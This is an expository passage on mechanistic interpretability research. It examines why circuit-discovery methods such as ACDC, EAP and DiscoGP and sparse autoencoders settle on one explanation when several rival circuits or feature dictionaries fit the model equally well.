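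In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on the larger group S6, over 99% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of those neurons were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without concentration left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They argued that the logits match the predicted traces only because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share, and they proved that such a count would correlate with the traces. In their view, cosets explained nearly everything that representations explained, and also why the neurons took so few distinct values.

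### What both had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained networks on the same task and concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. In the representation account, the ReLU step was a black box. The coset account specified when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but many sets of weights would make them cancel in the same cases, and some of those sets would give wrong answers.

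The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices shuffle among themselves. For permutations of four objects, one such set points to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation swaps corners. For S5 the smallest set in the standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and for inputs x and y it adds the following to the score of each answer z, up to scaling:

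−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

Here a is a fixed direction, not an input, and all the neurons for that representation share it. The sum over all 25 pairs depends only on how z differs from the correct answer, and Wu and colleagues proved that the sum is largest when z is correct.

The formula also accounts for both earlier findings. The term bᵀρ(x)a is a combination of entries of the matrix ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It also takes at most five values, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues had found, because a permutation can only move b to one of the five vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that an input weight with both properties must have this form, and that neither property alone is enough.

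Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favour simple representations, meaning those with small matrices. But networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. Wu and colleagues point out that the first needs at least 5² = 25 neurons and the second at least 10² = 100. Networks learn the representations of S5 more often the smaller their minimum vector sets are. The networks did seem to favour simple solutions, but researchers could identify the right measure of simplicity only after they had the right explanation.

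### Why good tests didn't settle it

Stander and colleagues hadn't relied on correlations alone. They altered their networks in several ways and checked that accuracy changed as the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The results went the same way:

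| Change to the network | Accuracy, S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
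| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The coset account passed these tests, but other accounts would pass them too. The absolute-value test also lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues had singled out this result as something the representation account doesn't predict, but it isn't evidence for cosets in particular.

The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues had a different limitation. They measured how much of each neuron lay in the space spanned by a representation's entries. Wu and colleagues found structure inside that space, in the particular combination of entries each neuron uses. Even a high score for variance explained can't show that structure.

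The preference for simple explanations may partly explain the dispute. "The network multiplies matrices" is a short, satisfying description, and the account that replaced it is longer than either of the first two. The coset clusters were also visible when the first team set them aside. But each team stopped at an account that had passed their tests, and neither compared a short explanation with a longer one and chose the short one for its length. Stander and colleagues had even noticed the representation pattern early on and kept looking because they didn't yet know what it meant. The dispute is good evidence that two incompatible accounts can both look complete, but it only weakly supports the claim that parsimony was the cause.

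The longer account is incomplete too. Following Gross and colleagues, Wu and colleagues turned it into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Across 100 networks trained on S5, these proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, against 0% for a proof based on cosets. The team may have made the coset proof needlessly pessimistic, so its 0% doesn't refute the coset account. The 50.4% is an average over some networks with guarantees near 100% and others with none. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the new explanation, either because the direction *a* varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. Those 45 still showed both patterns reported by the earlier teams, and nobody has fully explained how they get the right answers.

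## How circuit discovery settles on one circuit

The two teams that studied permutation networks worked largely by hand, and each published one explanation. Researchers who study language models now often use an algorithm to find circuits, and each run usually also returns one circuit. The common algorithms remove connections one at a time, rank them by estimated importance, or learn which ones to keep. All favour small circuits, but they treat redundant parts differently.

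### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) automates the kind of patching experiment that Wang and colleagues ran by hand. The researcher supplies pairs of prompts. The model can do the task on the clean prompt, while the corrupted prompt lacks the information that the task depends on. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it does the following:

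1. It replaces the activation travelling along the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how much the model's output changes.
3. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let D(C) be the divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of the current circuit C. ACDC removes edge e if

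D(C without e) − D(C) < τ.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but the damage from thousands of harmless-looking removals can add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used thresholds below 0.002 on five language models, and the resulting circuits diverged from the full models by 0.24 to 0.50.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduces ACDC and reports that the method recovers most of a circuit researchers had already found by hand. This is a sensible check, but it treats the earlier circuit as the right answer, so it can't show whether ACDC overlooked an equally good one.

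Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each write the right name into the residual stream, and either is enough for a correct answer. ACDC visits A first. Corrupting A's output doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies the name, so ACDC removes A. With A gone, corrupting B's output makes the answer wrong, so ACDC keeps B and reports it alone as the mechanism. It would have reported A if it had visited B first.

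Lowering the threshold wouldn't keep A in the circuit. Removing A doesn't reduce accuracy, so any threshold above zero allows it. ACDC drops A because its rule is to remove anything the remaining circuit doesn't need.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that this happens wherever components combine like an OR gate. ACDC starts from a clean run and corrupts parts of it, which the paper calls noising. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores parts of it. In the two-head case, restoring either A or B alone fixes the answer, so denoising finds both. But if the model needs both heads, as in an AND gate, restoring only one does nothing. The paper proves that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. It also proves that the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains just one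 edge from each OR gate, which can be any edge in that gate.

### Ranking edges by estimated effect

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a small change in each activation. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The software scores every edge on every prompt and averages the scores across prompts. The circuit is then the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

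The two heads' scores depend on where the software measures the gradient. Let a and b be the heads' contributions, each 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and let the output be min(1, a + b). On the clean prompt the sum is 2, so a small change to either head leaves the output at 1. Both heads therefore score 0, and the ranking discards the entire mechanism. On the corrupted prompt both score 1. A refinement called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over a series of steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second, so both heads score ½.

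EAP-IG gives the two heads equal scores, so the limit on circuit size determines whether the circuit includes both. If the researcher stops adding components as soon as the circuit is faithful enough, it includes only one head, and which one depends on how the software orders ties. In this case, a looser limit would bring back the missing head.

Ranking can also fail because EAP scores edges separately, so the top-ranked edges may not connect into a working circuit. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at matched circuit sizes on a copying task. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%.

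### Learning which edges to keep

Other methods treat the choice of edges as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a number l_e for each edge e. A function σ squashes this number to a value between 0 and 1, which acts roughly as the probability of keeping the edge. In DiscoGP, a method of this kind that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, build on, training tries to reduce

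L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete.

The fidelity term rewards circuits that do the task, and the completeness term discourages leaving a working mechanism outside the circuit. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges, so every edge that training keeps adds to the loss. The weights λ_s and λ_c control how much the sparsity and completeness terms count.

In the two-head case, a circuit with both heads is as faithful as a circuit with one, but its sparsity penalty is twice as large. If fidelity and sparsity were the only terms, training would keep one head, and random starting values and noise would determine which. If λ_s were zero, the loss would not favor dropping either. The completeness term favors keeping both, because a circuit with only A leaves out B, which can still do the task. Whether both heads remain therefore depends on the weights of the sparsity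 and completeness terms.

DiscoGP looks for standalone circuits, so it sets every excluded edge to zero. Edge Pruning, a related method, instead fills excluded edges with corrupted or average activations, which can still carry useful information.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Real networks rarely contain two identical heads. The backup name movers in the 2022 IOI study are perhaps the best-known near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues identified eight, whose behavior varied even before the knockout. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the giver's name from its first mention, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

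Other researchers have found similar self-repair elsewhere. In what they call the "hydra effect", ablating an important head or layer causes another component to take over its function.

Self-repair can distort the results of a search that tests components by removing them. Removing a name mover may have little effect because a backup compensates, so ACDC may discard a head that the intact model relies on. ACDC then keeps the backup because the remaining circuit depends on it. The final circuit could therefore do the task by a route that the model normally uses only when damaged. Heads A and B, by contrast, were both active all along. A faithfulness score can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only what the reduced circuit does.

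### Four meanings of "minimal"

Algorithms that guarantee a minimal circuit may guarantee quite different kinds of minimality. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four notions of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the output always equals x₂.

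| Notion | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit in the example still contains unnecessary components. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which is sufficient on its own.

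Subset-minimality removes waste like this but allows rivals. One subset-minimal circuit is v₁ alone, which reads x₂ directly. Four others reconstruct x₂ by combining either copy of x₁ with either copy of x₁ XOR x₂. Cardinal minimality selects v₁ because it is one node shorter. Whichever of these circuits is taken as the mechanism, the remaining nodes cancel out. For example, if v₂ and v₄ are the mechanism, then v₁, v₃, v₅ and v₆ cancel out. Cancellation therefore gives no reason to prefer v₁, and only the node count favours it.

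The result is worse for the two heads, because each head alone satisfies all four definitions, while the circuit with both fails even the weakest. It fails because it stays faithful when either head is removed. Of the definitions discussed so far, only Wang and colleagues' version of minimality allows the circuit with both heads.

Hadad and colleagues also work out which kind of minimality each search procedure guarantees. A single pass like ACDC's is guaranteed only to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, not necessarily at the end, while repeated passes end at a locally minimal one. A single pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ with v₂ isn't. It may often not be monotonic in language models either,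 because some heads make the right answer less likely.

In experiments on small image classifiers, they ran the same greedy search twice, checking faithfulness either on sampled inputs or with a proof that covered every input in a small neighbourhood. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the sampled check gave circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of these stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood. The circuits with proofs averaged 15.8 neurons, and all of them stayed faithful. So the sampled check let the search discard neurons that mattered for slightly different inputs. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling, and aren't yet practical for state-of-the-art models.

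### Looking for a second IOI circuit

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a language model has more than one good circuit for a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they first used DiscoGP to find a standalone IOI circuit, R, in GPT-2 small. They then searched again with an extra term in the loss, weighted by λ_o:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over the edges e in R,

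where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. This has the same form as the sparsity term but charges only for edges that R already uses. Reusing an edge therefore costs λ_s + λ_o, while a new edge costs only λ_s.

The procedure yielded two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges across both circuits, an overlap of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this graph, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The actual overlap is roughly twice that, but still very small.

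The circuits overlap more in their nodes than in their connections, with a node overlap of 64.2%. But each circuit includes around 70% of all nodes, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 54%.

The overlap penalty accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits had an edge overlap of 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the overlap was 20–26% with different seeds and 5–11% with the penalty. Researchers who reran the search a few times might take a 20% overlap as a sign of stability, since it is well above chance.

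Across 20 runs of the search with the penalty, the circuits averaged 928.5 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. With different seeds and no penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every run.

These counts make the circuits look almost unrelated, partly because an edge counts as shared only if all 20 runs include it. If each run has an 80% chance of picking up an edge that belongs to a common core, the chance that all 20 include it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 11 shared edges and set everything else to zero, the model still got over 90% of prompts right. So the 20 circuits differ in most of their edges but share a small part that can do most of the task, at least by this measure.

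Removing each circuit from the model gives another reason to doubt that the two work like heads A and B. If they were independent mechanisms, removing one should leave the other working. But removing the 1,158-edge circuit lowered accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though about 93% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit lowered it to 45.8%. Neither circuit could take over from the other, perhaps because the 96 shared edges are vital to both, or perhaps because the leftover edges interfere with the computation once part of the network is gone.

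Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that such rivals should be common, because there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable effects on the output. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If the possible effects fall into 1,000 bins, at least one bin must hold 185 or more circuits. With enough edges, some circuits in the same bin will barely overlap. Because their effects are similar, they will give the same answers, provided the model's output favors the right name clearly enough.

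The argument assumes that the edges' effects are roughly additive, which ignores much of what a transformer does. The counting also shows only that two circuits resemble each other. Concluding that they resemble the full model requires a separate assumption, that pruning changes the model's scores only slightly. The theorem makes rival circuits plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

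### The order of the search

Chen and colleagues also checked older methods. ACDC works backwards through the layers, but the heads within a layer run in parallel, and their numbering is arbitrary. By default, ACDC visits them in numerical order. They shuffled that order without changing the threshold.

With corrupted activations in place of the removed edges, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them, 174 appeared in all. With zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and overlapped less, with only 302 of 6,951 edges appearing in every run. This would be expected if many edges can stand in for each other and the search discards whichever it reaches first. But the order doesn't determine everything, since about half of an average circuit survived every reordering in the version with corrupted activations.

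Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't visit edges in any order, but its circuits still changed when the researchers swapped the names in the prompts, even though the names are irrelevant to the task. The circuits overlapped less as the researchers allowed more edges. We would expect this pattern if the strongest edges were stable and the weak ones were interchangeable.

### A circuit with three edges

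Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subset that still worked and found a single path of three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of one attention head in layer 10 (the content the head copies), and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this path gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

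The three edges look indispensable at first. Removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. With them banned from the start, DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then split the prompts by template. In one, the receiver comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"), and in the other, the giver does ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). For each template alone, DiscoGP found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three edges. They conclude that the path seems essential only because researchers treat IOI as one task.

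But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier, because a circuit for a single template could copy the name in a fixed position. Such a circuit doesn't show that the model can do the full task without the path.

They also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. The reported accuracies are:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
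| All three | 31.2% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the graph. If the edges form a chain, removing one breaks it, so removing a second should do little further harm. The edges into and out of the attention head are the clearest case. Removing either alone lowers performance by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 68. The head's other connections to later layers seem unlikely to explain such a gap. Three parallel routes, of which the model needs two, would explain why removing any one edge does little harm but removing any two does a lot. It is also odd that removing the first MLP layer's input barely affects performance, since Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP layer whose removal hurt performance on the task. Either the graph or the figures may contain an error, so the table only weakly supports the claim that no single edge is indispensable.

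Ablation code is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in an existing program for GPT-2 small. The code was supposed to switch off one head, but it acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it switched off a slice of the mixture instead. None of the five heads that looked most important under the faulty code were in the top five after the correction.

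### What a circuit does alone and what the model does

Even an accurate standalone circuit may not show how the intact model works. For example, the attention head in the three-edge path is what Wang and colleagues call a negative name mover. In the intact model, this head lowers the score of names it attends to, and its direct effect works against the right answer.

The three-edge path probably works in isolation because it counts names. An attention head's query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to. The path cuts both inputs, so the head can't tell positions apart and should spread its attention evenly across the prompt. John occurs twice and Mary once, so a head that suppresses every name it attends to will suppress John about twice as strongly, which leaves Mary with the higher score. If this is right, the shortest IOI circuit uses an algorithm that exists only because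 the researchers switched off the rest of the network.

Zero ablation makes such results more likely. Huang points out that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so a change in performance could come partly from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Accuracy can also hide differences between circuits. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on Huang's copying task, where damage to a head could make the model less confident without changing any answers. Similarly, two circuits with 100% accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments may assign very different probabilities to the same words, including the names.

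One of their own results suggests that a stricter test would rule out many rivals. They ran Edge Pruning with two training targets. A task-specific target considered only the answer to the task, while a KL target rewarded circuits for matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token:

| Task and target | Lowest edge overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
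| IOI, task-specific | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring, task-specific | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring, full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

In the docstring task, the model completes Python documentation. For both tasks, matching the full distribution made the circuits larger and more alike. Size alone can't explain the extra agreement, because random circuits with 499 edges would still overlap by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the broader target keeps edges that have little to do with the task, so the agreement reveals little about the task's mechanism. But it also seems likely that several circuits can fit a target based on two names, and that matching more of the model's behaviour rules out some of them.

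### Many circuits with one mechanism

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that A B C D ... A B C should continue with D. Four sets of words each covered a different frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth was drawn in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

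Two circuits from the same band had an average edge overlap of 80% in the smallest model but 39% in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points less. An analyst could easily conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

The tests of function didn't support the idea that the bands use separate mechanisms. When the team took edges that appeared only in one band's circuits and added them to the core shared by all bands, the edges helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. Swapping internal activations between bands also made no consistent difference. To check that its tests could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models did differ in function.

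The edges common to all five sets recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, but those common to *most* sets recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The 11 edges shared by all 20 IOI circuits may therefore greatly understate what those circuits have in common. This evidence is indirect, though, because Makou and colleagues studied another task and didn't try to make the circuits differ.

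They conclude that ACDC samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. If so, the circuits are competing claims about where in the model the same algorithm runs.

Whether researchers notice the differences depends on how they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the algorithm rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

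### Different mechanisms within one task

The rival explanations discussed so far cover the same prompts. A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts, in which case the usual workflow combines the mechanisms instead of choosing between them.

Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. In the other, called entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. Their faithfulness score is 1 if a circuit matches the model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the circuits scored as follows:

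| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, while the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it contains two mechanisms.

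The team then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule that gives the answer. One IOI variant, for instance, used three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

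| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. Still, some failures were large. A circuit that found the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

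Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores before averaging the scores, then find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypothesized mechanisms that still need testing.

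Averaging scores across prompts could also hide a mechanism that few prompts use. An edge that scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1. It ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt, so a tight limit on circuit size would drop it first. In the half-and-half mixture, both mechanisms were common enough for their edges to stay in the circuit, which hid only the fact that the edges belonged to two mechanisms.

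### Circuits that change with the sample

The circuit found for a single task varies with the prompts in the dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces this to three steps. Each edge is scored by its causal effect, which differs from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly. Averaging the scores over a limited dataset adds error. The final cutoff then keeps or drops each edge, so small differences in score can change the circuit. The exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small on two tasks. One limitation acknowledged in the paper is that its stability measures count all edges equally, so a stable core could exist among less important edges that come and go.

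Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the variation to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the way. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and sums the results.

For example, suppose the input moves from 0 to 1 in steps, with t as its position. One edge carries a = t² and adds a² to the output, and another carries b = t and adds 0.9b. Patching the first edge changes the output by 1 and patching the second changes it by 0.9, so the first should rank higher. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives the first edge only about 0.67, because it weights all the steps equally even though a changes fastest near the end. If the circuit could include only one edge, EAP-IG would wrongly select the second.

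Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, at similar faithfulness. Part of the instability was therefore avoidable error rather than a sign of rival mechanisms.

Rephrasing the prompts had a larger effect, and better scoring didn't remove it. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers suspect that no circuit can cover a whole task, because it's always possible to write another template.

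A third kind of variation is less serious than it looks. A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on a single prompt because the score divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, which can be small. If the model shifts a probability by 0.02 and the circuit shifts it by 0.06, the circuit is off by 200%, even though the two shifts differ by only 0.04.

### Separating sparsity from other causes

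In the two-head example, the reward for sparsity can hide a rival, because without it, nothing pushes the mask to drop either head. Likewise, in the theorem about OR gates, requiring the smallest faithful set excludes the other edges.

None of the language-model experiments isolates sparsity so cleanly. Chen and colleagues varied the penalty for reusing edges, and the rivals they found were no larger than the circuits from ordinary runs. The 20 IOI circuits averaged 928.5 edges with the penalty and 987.0 without it, so a preference for small circuits is unlikely to have rejected the rivals for their size. They stayed hidden because each run returns one circuit, though a tool could search for a family of them. Sparsity may explain why a run doesn't return two rivals merged into one larger circuit, but showing that would require repeating the search with a weaker sparsity term.

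ACDC's visiting order is arbitrary, and shuffling it changes which edges survive. The experiment kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how many more edges would survive under a lower one. The comparison of training targets changed what the circuit had to reproduce, and the circuits from different templates or task variants differed because the prompts did. Wu, Tonin and Cevher did examine sparsity, but in the model rather than the circuit. They hoped that a model trained to be sparse would use one compact circuit for all templates, and found no strong evidence that it did.

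Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up and one step down from their chosen value. Circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but how much band-specific edges helped on other bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. This suggests that their conclusion about a common mechanism doesn't depend on the exact strength of the pressure towards small circuits. They weren't looking for redundant routes, so we don't know whether the larger circuits contained alternatives that the smaller ones had lost.

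## How sparse autoencoders split, absorb and rearrange features

A small circuit of heads and neurons can still be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Many researchers therefore translate activations into the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before they look for mechanisms. SAE training adds its own parsimony pressure by rewarding the use of few latents on each input, which can change what the latents represent.

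### What training rewards

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard design. Let x be the network's activations at one place for one token. The SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder weights W_enc and offset b_enc turn x into f, a much longer list with one number per latent. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

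‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) measures how heavily the SAE uses its latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Ideally S would be the number of active latents (L0), but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The original SAEs use the sum of the activations (L1) instead. An SAE could reduce this sum by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, so training keeps every direction at length 1. The newer TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest activations on each input.

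Neither version penalizes the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 100,000 latents is penalized no more than one of 1,000 if both use 50 at a time. An SAE can often shorten its description of each input by enlarging its dictionary, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's warning that measures of simplicity can disagree applies here.

### How a general latent develops a gap

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe what happens when one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction h. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. On an ordinary S word, ignoring everything else about it, x = s. On "short", both are present, so x = s + h. The SAE can represent "short" in two ways:

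| Latents used for "short" | Active latents | Sum of activations | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for s and one for h | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent along s + h | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent needs an activation of √2 because s + h has length √2 and the latent's direction has length 1. Its sparsity penalty is lower by either measure, and the reconstruction is just as good.

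To lower the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder has to keep the S latent off for "short" and on for other S words. The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of x with s − h, which is (s − h)·s = 1 for an ordinary S word and (s − h)·(s + h) = 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". In the result, called feature absorption, the S latent activates for words that start with S except "short", and the "short" latent also carries the information about the first letter.

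Training can also reach absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily as the "short" latent takes over a growing share δ of the S direction. Their proof doesn't fix the merged direction's length at 1, but the loss also falls steadily with that constraint. The sum of activations on "short" is then √(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ, which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize this sum, but merging the two latents frees a place in its budget for another latent.

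In this example, the two dictionaries fit the activations equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the reward for sparsity. That reward favors the dictionary that does not match how the activations were produced.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four features, each with its own direction. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, feature 0's latent stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. So the penalty causes this error only where features overlap in a particular way, though the overlap needn't be perfect. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, feature 0's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

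### Absorption in a language model

The "short" example comes from a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. One of the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents, number 6510, looks like a "starts with S" detector. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect detector and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. It does not fire on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

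Chanin and colleagues showed that latent 1085 supplies the missing "starts with S" information on "short". They found the "starts with S" direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in that direction as latent 6510 does, but on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it had little effect.

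To measure how common such gaps are, they worked through the alphabet:

1. Train a probe to recognise each first letter.
2. Find the latent, or the few latents, that best track that letter.
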